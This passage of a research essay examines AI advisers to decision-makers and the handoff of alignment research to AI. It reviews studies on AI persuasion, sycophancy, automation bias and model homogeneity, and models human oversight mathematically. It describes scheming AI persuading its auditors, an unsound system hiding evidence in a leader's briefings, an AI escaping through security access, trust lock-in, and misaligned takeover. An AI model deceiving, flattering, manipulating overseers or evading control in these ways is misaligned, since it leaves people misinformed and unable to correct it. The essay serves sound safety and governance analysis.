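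Blocking a note in this way is easier than promoting one. In the earlier example, 80% of each side supported the second note, and it scored 0.5. If 20 more people on the right rated it unhelpful, support there would fall to 40% and the score to 0.3, so X would hide it. The 2022 version of the system ignored people whose early ratings too often disagreed with the final verdict, so the campaigners would have needed accounts with good records. Even so, simulations by Truong and colleagues suggest that small coordinated groups can influence which notes appear.

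Tools for making agreements raise a different problem, because an agreement can suit everyone who took part and harm people who didn't. The Habermas Machine could help five AI companies write a joint safety standard, but it could equally help them find the weakest standard all five would accept, or agree on how to avoid regulation. Its method wouldn't prevent this, because it searches for whatever its participants will endorse.

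Tessler and colleagues say the participants must be representative of the people concerned and must take part in good faith. A government could require representative participants when it runs a citizens' assembly, but not in a private negotiation. It could require companies to disclose any agreement they reach about AI safety and to give regulators access to the drafts and criticisms behind it. That would expose some collusion, but companies could hide an agreement by negotiating it with a tool that kept no records.

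## What happens when decision-makers depend on AI advice

Most leaders who want AI advice can ask an ordinary chatbot what to do, without needing a specialised negotiation tool. Usually nobody else will know, which makes official use hard to study. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he quite often used chatbots for a second opinion. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) mentions that members of Britain's House of Commons appear to use AI to help write political speeches. Neither example shows whether AI changed a decision.

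Staff at AI companies depend on AI more visibly. OpenAI's researchers work out some of their ideas with the company's coding assistant, and by August Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. But these facts show how much of the work AI does, not how much people rely on it to make decisions. A researcher could let AI write all her code and still decide for herself whether a model is safe to release.

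The best experiments on how AI affects people's judgement tested members of the public, mostly in a single short conversation. They can show how an AI adviser might mislead an official, but not how often that happens in government.

### Persuasion by sheer quantity

An AI system can noticeably change people's political opinions in a few minutes. In Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), nearly 77,000 British adults rated how much they agreed with a political position before and after an online conversation. Some of them talked with a chatbot that had been instructed to change their minds.

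The chatbot was most persuasive when researchers told it to offer facts and evidence. It then moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 when they told it only to be as persuasive as it could. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than that basic instruction. Giving it personal information about the listener added less than half a point on average, so an AI adviser wouldn't need to know much about an official to influence her.

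The methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o had to argue from facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with about 78% under the other instructions. The errors may be a side effect of these methods, perhaps because a model runs out of good arguments when it has to make many. When researchers told one model to make things up, its claims became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive.

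AI is now better at persuading people in text conversations than very skilled humans are. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. Afterwards, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions studying and practising against the AI, but it still moved opinions 4.1 points further than they did.

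AI lost this advantage and tied with the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write at a person's length and speed, with messages of about 50 words that arrived after a minute and a half. Normally it replied almost instantly with nearly 300 words, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under the limits. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People who read a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel their partner had lied to them.

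Knowing her subject may protect an official from AI persuasion a little. In one experiment, AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less. But even the better-informed people were survey participants, and someone who has worked on a policy for ten years might be harder to persuade.

The effect also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, an average change of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. This is reassuring about a single conversation, but even a brief change of mind can matter if an official signs an agreement that afternoon. She may also consult the same adviser every day, and nobody knows whether repeated conversations would keep the effect going.

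All of these AI systems had instructions to persuade, which an honest adviser would not have. The danger is greatest when whoever trains or instructs the adviser has an interest in the decision, as an AI company does when a government asks the company's model how to regulate the company. A scheming AI system could use the same methods on its auditors.

### Advisers that agree too much

An adviser can become sycophantic without anyone intending harm. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared how 11 AI models and a large number of people responded to requests for advice. The models' responses endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people's did. Some requests came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. In 2,000 cases where forum users had decided that the poster behaved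 badly, the models' responses sided with the poster 51% of the time.

This approval affects how people judge themselves. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. Those who got a sycophantic model were 25% more convinced that they were in the right than those who got a non-sycophantic one, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were keener to use it again.

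In a 2025 preprint of the same research, Cheng and colleagues report that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. An AI adviser could leave out other people's views in the same way without telling a minister anything false. If she asks whether her plan to approve a new model is reasonable, it could list the good reasons for approval and omit what the safety team would say.

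Telling people that a reply came from an AI system did not protect them. In a separate experiment with imagined conflicts, sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective. This is a problem for the first view, because Finnveden's trusted government adviser would be useful only if officials saw it as objective. If such an adviser were even slightly sycophantic, its reputation for objectivity could strengthen the effect of its sycophancy.

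The experiments were about quarrels with friends, which differ from policy decisions, and a minister usually has colleagues and opponents who will contradict her. The experiments also compared two kinds of AI reply, so some of the difference may come from the critical replies making people less sure of themselves. Still, a leader who has made up her mind may turn to a chatbot because her colleagues disagree with her.

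### When people stop using their own judgement

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it properly. Shi and colleagues may have seen it when they tested AI help with breaking hard questions into parts. On questions the model got wrong, people who had the help did much worse than people who didn't.

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic at the time, looked for a broader loss of independence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. They count a person as disempowered if her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions conflict with her values. They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system might wrongly tell her that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might pressure her into ranking economic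 needs above the environment when those aren't her priorities. Or, in the case probably most familiar to busy officials, she might be short of time and have it write her comment to the planning authority, which then doesn't reflect her views.

Conversations rarely reveal what a person truly values, so the researchers had an AI model rate each one's potential to disempower the user. About one in 1,300 had severe potential to give the user false beliefs, and severe potential for the other two kinds of harm was rarer. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of harm, compared with about 5% for society and culture and under 1% for software.

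Some users came to regret following the advice. After sending personal messages that Claude had written, they told it things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs that people had acted against their own values in only 0.018% of conversations, but this figure must leave out everyone who never came back to say so.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. Such conversations also seemed to become more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, though this could be because different people were sending feedback.

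These rates are a poor guide to what happens in government. They come from consumers, many of whom wanted help with personal problems, and the researchers could examine only one conversation at a time. An official who approves sensible-looking AI memos every morning might gradually stop questioning them, even if no single conversation looks alarming.

### Advisers that think alike

If ministries all consult similar models, they could all miss the same option. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) asked more than 70 models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 is identical. Answers from different models were almost as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. The paper warns that combining several models may therefore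 add less variety than people expect.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, think this evidence is weaker than it looks. The original paper compared its results only with answers to unrelated questions, which have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues examined pairs of answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, and found that 20% to 32% of these also had a similarity above 0.8. Much of the measured similarity could therefore arise because the answers address the same question.

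This criticism doesn't explain the whole effect, because pairs in the original research passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs. When 15 newer models wrote metaphors about time, about 80% of their answers compared it to a river. But nobody collected human answers to the same questions, so we don't know whether people would be much more original. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the instructions reliably produced more varied answers, so an official might recover some of the missing variety by asking for it.

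Larger-scale evidence comes from science, though much of it concerns specialised AI tools rather than advisers. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) analysed 41.3 million research papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics that scientists studied shrank by 4.63% with AI adoption, and engagement between scientists fell by 22%, according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*. This is probably because AI draws people towards subjects with plenty of data. In AI safety, the same effect could shift work towards problems that already have benchmarks and away from questions that nobody knows how to measure.

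Other research points the opposite way. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI tended to be more novel and more cited, especially when researchers adapted AI to their own field. This could be consistent with the narrowing, because each paper could be more original while the field as a whole covers fewer topics. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. After its release, basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown grew by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins with known structures. By supplying the missing data, AlphaFold made these neglected proteins easier to study. An AI adviser might similarly broaden a minister's options if it were designed to look for evidence on neglected ones.

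### When AI moves people towards the truth

Persuasive AI can also correct mistaken beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found that conversations with AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Costello and other colleagues later found that AI could also persuade people to adopt such theories. We therefore can't judge from an AI system's persuasiveness alone whether it will leave people better informed.

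It would help if true claims were easier to argue for than false ones. Finnveden, writing for Forethought in 2024, cited a test called "web of lies" in which models seemed significantly better at persuading people of true claims. Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025 also offer some support. Telling a model to fabricate did not make it more persuasive, and training models on earlier successful conversations raised the accuracy of their claims by about 5 percentage points without making the models less persuasive.

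This evidence suggests that a truthful adviser is at no great disadvantage. But people in the later experiments couldn't notice false claims, which suggests that they won't reliably choose a truthful adviser over a misleading one. The accuracy of the advice would then depend mostly on the people who train and instruct the system.

Officials already get biased advice from lobbyists and flattery from staff who want promotion. Some of the models in the 2026 experiments were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. A ministry that replaced a lobbyist's briefing with a carefully tested AI system might well be better informed, even if the system made mistakes.

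### How bad advice could last

People usually abandon an adviser whose mistakes they can see. Forethought worries about two situations in which they might not.

In epistemic misalignment, a tool steers its users' beliefs away from the truth in ways they don't detect. This can happen when developers have enough feedback to make a tool powerful but the feedback rewards the wrong thing. User ratings are one example, since people in both Cheng's and Sharma's research rated some potentially harmful replies more highly. A developer who trained on those ratings could produce an adviser that officials liked better each year while it became worse at telling them what they needed to know. This could happen even if the tool wasn't scheming or seeking power. Having a second AI system judge the answers might not fix the problem, because that system could have subtle errors of its own.

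Forethought gives a decision about digital minds as an example of what could go wrong. A misled society might hand the universe over to AI systems that aren't conscious, or mistreat ones that are. People might never discover the mistake, because later events may not reveal which AI systems were conscious.

Trust lock-in happens when a tool keeps trust it doesn't deserve because it is already widely used. Suppose a ministry adopts an AI adviser in 2027. By 2030 its staff know how to use the adviser, its records are in the adviser's format, and other ministries rely on the adviser too. When a better system appears, an official asks the adviser whether to switch. The adviser's developer, which wants to keep the ministry as a customer, could easily have trained the adviser to praise itself and find fault with its rivals.

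These two problems could reinforce each other. People have no reason to stop using a tool that misleads them in ways they don't notice, and the longer they use it, the fewer independent sources they may have to compare it with. But avoiding early tools altogether could also backfire. Forethought points out that some tool will get the advantage of being first, and if everyone who worries about lock-in stays away, that tool may be built by people who don't worry about it.

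### Possible safeguards

Independent audits would give officials a reason to trust an AI adviser other than liking it. Finnveden suggests publishing the share of an AI system's statements that are clearly true, debatable or clearly false, and checking whether its statements to different audiences contradict each other. Auditors could probably do much of this cheaply, because the automated fact-checker in the 2025 persuasion experiments agreed closely with professional fact-checkers. However, an adviser could pass by making only true statements and leaving out whatever its user didn't want to hear.

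Another of Finnveden's proposals would catch some of those omissions by testing whether people answer questions about a subject better or worse after discussing related topics with the AI system. If they did systematically worse, the system would be misleading them even if each of its statements was true. The test would work well for economic statistics, but not for a question like how much risk a country should accept, since nobody has the right answer to check theirs against.

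Consulting AI models from several competing developers protects mainly against the bias of any one developer. An official drafting rules for OpenAI could also consult its rivals' models, though those rivals may have their own reasons to want OpenAI regulated. This helps much less with mistakes that all the models share. Jiang and colleagues' results give reason to expect some shared mistakes, although it is uncertain how similar the models really are. Asking a person who distrusts all of the models may add more than asking another model.

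A second opinion is probably more useful if it argues against the first. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, people chose the right answer more often after two AI systems debated the question, but not after hearing from a single AI adviser. Both debaters had the same word limit, which seems important given how much persuasion depends on the number of claims. An official could also hide which option she prefers, or present her plan as someone else's, so that a sycophantic model is less likely to just agree with her.

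A ministry might go further and limit its AI adviser to short, slow replies. Staff would have time to check each claim but would get less information. The AI system under those limits was still as persuasive as the coached debaters.

Developers could publish specifications that set out how an AI adviser decides what to tell people. Outsiders could then challenge the rules or complain when the adviser broke them. But an adviser may not behave as its developers intended. Sharma and colleagues tested a model of the kind developers use to score replies during training. Although its makers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, it sometimes preferred the reply with more potential to disempower the user. Forethought therefore also wants records that outsiders can inspect, so that people have some way to settle disagreements about which tools to trust.

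Finnveden suggests a law banning companies from paying an AI developer to make its system favour them. He is more cautious about a law against AI systems stating falsehoods, because a government could use it against its opponents unless the law covered only blatant falsehoods.

An office could also have staff write down their own judgement before they see the AI adviser's in some routine cases, for example a random tenth. Later comparing both with what happened would help the office notice if the adviser was poor or if staff were getting worse at working alone. None of the research above tested this, and it would take time that busy offices may not want to spend.

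Not every skill is worth preserving. Sharma and colleagues point out that people who forget how to navigate by the stars but gain GPS haven't really lost any power over their lives. But an official who forgets how to recognise a weak safety case loses the skill she needs to notice when her AI adviser is wrong.

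## Whether human understanding and automated alignment are substitutes or complements

Two efforts are substitutes if doing more of one makes additional work on the other less valuable, and complements if it makes that work more valuable. For example, two smoke alarms are substitutes because the second is worth less to a family whose first alarm works well. A smoke alarm and a fire station are complements because the alarm is worth more to a family that lives near the station.

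Complements can still compete for the same money, as bread and butter do in a grocery budget. People can therefore disagree about whether to fund tutoring for officials or automated alignment research even if neither can replace the other.

### A backup or a link in a chain

Two small models, with invented numbers, show how either answer could be right. Suppose AI systems do the alignment research for a new AI system, and people then decide whether to rely on it. Let p be the probability that the new system is sound, meaning safe to rely on.

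In the backup model, people are the last check. A catastrophe needs an unsound system and people who accept it anyway, which they do with probability f:

chance of catastrophe = (1 − p) × f

Suppose automated research produces a good system with probability p = 0.7, and people fail to catch a bad one with probability f = 0.5. The chance that a bad system goes uncaught is then 15%. Halving f to 0.25 lowers that chance by 7.5 percentage points. If better automated research has already raised p to 0.9, halving f lowers it by only 2.5 points because there are fewer bad systems for people to catch, so human understanding and automated research are substitutes in this example.

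In the chain model, a sound system does no good until people recognise that it is sound, which they do with probability r:

chance of benefit = p × r

Raising r from 0.6 to 0.8 adds 14 percentage points if p is 0.7 and 18 if p is 0.9. Better automated research gives people more good systems to recognise, so the two efforts are complements.

The main difference between the models is what happens when people say no. In the backup model a refusal is safe, while in the chain model it gains nothing. In reality, refusing might leave the way open for a rival with a more dangerous system. Let q be the probability that a rival causes a catastrophe after a refusal, and assume that a sound system would have prevented it. The same improvements in judgement then reduce the chance of catastrophe by:

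p × 0.2 × q + (1 − p) × 0.25 × (1 − q)

The part before the plus sign comes from accepting sound systems that people would otherwise have refused. The rest comes from refusing unsound ones that they would otherwise have accepted. In percentage points, better judgement saves:

| Chance of a rival's catastrophe after a refusal (q) | If p = 0.7 | If p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 10.8 | 10.3 |
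| 80% | 12.7 | 14.9 |
| 100% | 14.0 | 18.0 |

The top row is the backup model and the bottom row is the chain model. With these numbers, the two efforts change from substitutes to complements when q passes about 56%. Other numbers would move that point, but making refusal more dangerous always shifts the efforts towards being complements. Someone who expects a worldwide halt and someone who expects a race could therefore disagree about whether the efforts are substitutes, even if they agree about how well people judge research.

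Real plans combine conditions that must all hold with backup ways of meeting some of them. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* lists eight conditions behind Google's April 2025 safety plan and warns that the plan fails if any one of them does. If each condition had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, all eight would hold only 43% of the time. But one of the conditions could be met in several ways, for example if the AI system that starts the process is aligned or if misalignment is easy to spot.

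### Who decides when to hand over

A full handoff takes people out of most later decisions, but people still have to decide to make it. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, describes an "indifference point", where people's best guess is that relying on the AI systems is no worse than the alternatives. He would hand over beyond that point. He warns that handing over at that point may become extremely risky as time runs out, because the alternatives get worse.

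To find this point, people have to judge how trustworthy the AI systems are, how dangerous the rivals are, and how much of the company's lead the systems will need after the handoff. Greenblatt expects nobody to understand that last question well, so people will have to guess. They could ask the systems, but they can't rely on the answer if the systems are untrustworthy.

After the handoff, he would let the AI systems decide whether to rely on a more capable successor, because they could spend a long time on an analysis that people would struggle to verify. In his plan, human understanding therefore complements automated research until the handoff and adds much less afterwards. If the systems aren't ready, people need enough understanding to make a clear case to others that there is a danger.

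Companies may never make this decision, however. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a roadmap by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen for a careful AI company with a small lead. They expect that in practice companies will keep building more capable systems until people are too slow to follow what is going on, and so hand off without ever choosing to. They would rather companies set thresholds in advance, watch for them, and hand off deliberately if that is the best option. Better explanations would do little for a company where nobody is responsible for stopping to decide whether to hand off.

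### Whether better supervision improves the research

Both models treat the quality of the research and the quality of human judgement as separate, but they may be linked, because people also train the AI systems that do the research. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* describes a "garbage-in, garbage-out" objection, which it attributes to Yudkowsky and Wentworth. Developers want AI's help with alignment because they don't know how to solve it themselves, so an AI system they train to do this research may just repeat their bad ideas.

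If the objection is right, better human understanding raises p as well as r. Suppose p rises from 0.7 to 0.8 and r from 0.6 to 0.8. In the chain model, the chance of benefit then goes from 42% to 64%, a gain of 22 points instead of the 14 from raising r alone. The gain could be larger at a company that relies heavily on AIs to do research, since one mistaken idea of good research could affect the work of thousands of copies.

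How much human understanding helps depends on the research. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers had a score to improve, and human ideas didn't help them. People's understanding was useful mainly for building a good benchmark. Automated research could also improve people's judgement, if it finds the better ways of catching mistakes that Carlsmith hopes for. Human understanding and automated alignment would then help each other, which is a better reason to call them complements than anything in the two small models. But if people's judgement has the systematic flaws that *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes, feedback from more people could reinforce the same errors.

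The comprehension bottleneck can make the two efforts perfect complements, so that more of one is useless without more of the other. Greenblatt and Larsen consider whether a company should build smarter AI systems before handing off, to get more safety research out of them. They currently think this wouldn't work, because the company would have to hold the systems back until people understood the results well enough to be sure they were correct, and the extra intelligence would add nothing until then.

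This holds only while the company requires human checking. Much of the appeal of a handoff is that people no longer slow the work down, but they also no longer check it.

### People, computing power and months

A manager with one more researcher to assign should strengthen the weaker link in the chain model, where the two are complements, and the more reliable safeguard in the backup model, where they are substitutes. In the chain model, with p at 0.7 and r at 0.6, raising r by ten points increases the chance of benefit from 42% to 49%, while raising p by ten points increases it to 48%. In the backup model, with p at 0.7 and f at 0.5, raising p by ten points cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15% to 10%, while lowering f by ten points cuts it only to 12%.

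This assumes that every point takes the same effort to gain. The first improvements usually take the least effort, which is a reason to do some of each in either case.

Human understanding and automated alignment compete for the same people. The few experts who can judge alignment research would also have to write an AI tutor's exercises, grade the AI researchers' work and plant flaws for reviewers to find, and each job leaves them less time for the others.

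Forethought expects computing power to limit tools for understanding once AI systems do most of the development. Those tools would then need the same chips as automated alignment research. But safety work took only about 6% of the computing power for research and development in Anthropic's sample week. A company in that position could use another 6% for tools for understanding and still have 88% left for everything else. Both efforts have more to gain from a larger share of computing power for safety than from taking chips from each other.

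Time is the hardest resource to share. Suppose q is 50%, so better judgement lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 10 percentage points. If achieving it takes three months, and each month of delay makes a rival 2 points more likely to cause a catastrophe first, the delay adds 6 points of risk and is worth it. At 5 points a month, the delay adds 15 points, and people would do better to decide with the judgement they have.

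How much a developer loses by slowing down for a month can also vary. Greenblatt and Larsen would use AI labour to gain time by improving the technology for verifying international agreements and demonstrating risks to governments. Officials who understood the danger would probably be more willing to act on those demonstrations, so human understanding could gain time that automated research needs. A slowdown may even lose the leader almost none of its advantage if a rival depends mainly on stealing the leader's models, because the rival would slow down too.

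### A leader who has only the AI's account

Keeping a person in charge might not secure the benefits of both human understanding and automated alignment. Daniel Kokotajlo's March 2026 draft, *Types of Handoff to AIs*, illustrates why with a child king who leaves the running of his kingdom to a trusted Grand Vizier. The king's word is still law, but anyone trying to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour would do better to study the Vizier than the king.

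His modern example comes from *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario he worked on. A human committee formally oversees an army of superintelligent AI systems that negotiates a treaty with its Chinese counterpart. The committee raises no objections because whenever it objected in the past, the systems patiently explained why it was wrong, and it ended up agreeing.

A commenter on Kokotajlo's draft described a president who makes every decision herself but bases each one on an AI system's briefings, and called this "decision handoff in disguise."

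In the backup model, the probability f concerns only cases where the system is unsound. If that system also writes the president's briefings, it could hide the evidence against itself, and f might be close to 1. With p at 0.7, the chance of catastrophe would then rise from 15% to nearly 30%. She could understand every page she was given and turn down many minor proposals without lowering that chance. She needs some information from sources the system can't control, such as inspectors who visit the laboratory or staff who run their own experiments.

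Kokotajlo's comparison can't distinguish a king who has surrendered his judgement to his Vizier from one who always agrees because the Vizier is right, since the Vizier's opinions predict the king's decisions equally well in both cases. A more informative test would be to slip a seriously flawed recommendation into a leader's papers now and then, with safeguards against carrying it out, and record how often she stops it. That would give a rough estimate of f for the kinds of flaw the testers thought to plant.

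Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, expect most people in power to hand off trust to AI systems too early and decisions too late. For a time, those systems could then be able to take over, while the people overseeing them mostly slow down useful work. Human approval would be reassuring but wouldn't make anyone much safer. The group isn't confident about this, and accepts that the arrangement could make sense if the systems were honest but had different values from the people they served.

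### Handing over one task at a time

People could also hand off some work and keep the rest. Greenblatt suggests that if AI systems were safe to rely on for everything except strategy, people could make the strategic choices until a later system was ready. People could also advise the systems on request. He expects this kind of partial handoff to matter well before a full one, but not to last, because human work could quickly become too slow to compete.

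A partial handoff lets people use AI most where they can check it best. It also leaves them with the slowest work, and the jobs they keep and the jobs they hand off depend on each other. Suppose a safety team lets AI systems run all its experiments but keeps the decision about whether to train a successor. If the team learns about the experiments only from the AI systems' reports, it is in the same position as the president with her briefings. It would be safer for people to keep a small part of every kind of work, including running a few experiments from start to finish.

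The danger doesn't divide as neatly as the decisions do, because an AI system that only maintains a company's computer security might still be able to let a scheming system escape.

### Taking control back

In August 2026, people who expect a handoff discussed whether AI systems might later return decisions to humans, or "hand back". The systems might conclude that the handoff had been a mistake, resolve the emergency that prompted it, or find that they couldn't stay trustworthy while becoming more capable. Even a misaligned system might hand back if it was still honest about whether it ought to. These possibilities are a reason not to dismantle human institutions during a handoff.

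A critic replied that keeping the institutions wouldn't be enough, because their staff could lose the skills they need to take over again. After a handoff, people would mostly answer questions and review proposals, so they would practise judging somebody else's solutions but not finding the options, choosing under pressure or carrying out the decision. Their reviews could still sound competent years after they had lost the ability to do the work. A successful handoff would make this worse, since no failure would expose the loss and keeping people trained would look like a waste of money.

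No one has tested this on a government, but in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers who had used AI fell furthest behind those who hadn't on finding errors in code. Much as airlines send pilots to a simulator, an institution could have a team work through an old crisis without AI several times a year, from the first reports to a final decision. Using old cases would avoid delaying current ones, but it would take up scarce experts' time, and nobody knows how much practice would be enough.

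Maintaining human competence is mostly a backup, so it is less valuable the more reliable the AI systems are. But people have to do it before they know how reliable the systems are. It could also be useful in a handoff to AI that goes well, because AI systems that were weak at philosophy or unsure what people valued would need capable people to consult.

Handback protects people from honest mistakes but does little against a scheming AI, which has no reason to offer it. People need some physical means of taking control from a scheming AI. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a proposed agreement between the United States and China that would build something like this into the hardware. Computing power built after the deal would be destroyed if the deal broke down, for example with kill switches that the rival country controls. These are meant to stop countries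 from cheating, so the people who need them might not control them if the AI systems were the problem.

Some people doubt that a way back is desirable. On Forethought's podcast, Adelstein and Moorhouse discussed whether a handoff should be reversible or whether we should "tie ourselves to the mast". If people are likely to reject good moral advice, that is a reason to want a handoff they can't undo. But there is a stronger reason to keep a way back if the first AI systems could be wrong about ethics, because an irreversible mistake could last as long as the systems do.

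### What each lead allows

How far human understanding can replace automated research depends mostly on time. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts plans by how much time political will can secure for safety work. In Plan A, strong international cooperation secures about ten years. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company uses its lead of two to nine months. In Plan D, there is little more than a small safety team inside a mostly uninterested company.

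Nobody knows how long human researchers would need to make a superintelligence safe, but suppose it would take them 25 years. If people do a share h of that work themselves, the project will take at least 25 × h years, however fast AI systems do the rest. People could then do up to 40% of the work under Plan A, 4% to 12% under Plan B, and about 1% to 3% under Plan C. If the work would take human researchers only five years, people could do all of it under Plan A, and their shares under Plans B and C would be five times as large.

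Only a halt with no fixed end would let people do all the alignment research themselves, however long it took. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a worldwide moratorium that would last until the field was justifiably confident that it could continue without catastrophic risk. Refusing a doubtful system would be fairly safe while the moratorium held, so the backup model would apply. Human understanding could then completely replace automated alignment research, if people can solve the problem at all.

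Ten years would let human understanding replace a good deal of automated alignment, but probably not all of it. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, but does not predict that this will happen. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the researchers think people can slow superintelligence down but can't prevent it. Even under Plan A, people would eventually rely on AI. In a comment on *AI 2040*, one of its authors wrote that by the end "we should mostly be handing off to the AIs". He added that making them good enough at philosophy might be very difficult.

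With one to three years, the two efforts are mainly complements. People couldn't do most of the research, but they could check the results that matter most. As they got better at checking, they could use more of what the AI systems produced.

If people had only a few months, they could do little more than decide whether and when to hand off the research to AI. They would need to understand the subject already, because there would be no time to learn it. Human understanding would strongly complement automated research in making that decision, but it would have little value as a substitute. Greenblatt and Larsen, who assume a lead of 1 to 12 months, say that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even if a company follows their roadmap.

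With almost no lead or support, better judgement at the moment of handoff might not change anything, because the people who have that judgement wouldn't be making the decision. Explaining the danger to the decision-makers could help more, if it persuaded them to set aside the months that Plan C requires.

How much time people have to learn about alignment depends on when AI systems are ready to take over alignment research, as well as on how far ahead the leading company is. If the systems are ready in 2035, officials could spend years learning to judge the research, even if the leading company is then only three months ahead. If they are ready in 2027, only people who already know the field will be able to help, unless governments first agree to a pause long enough to train others.
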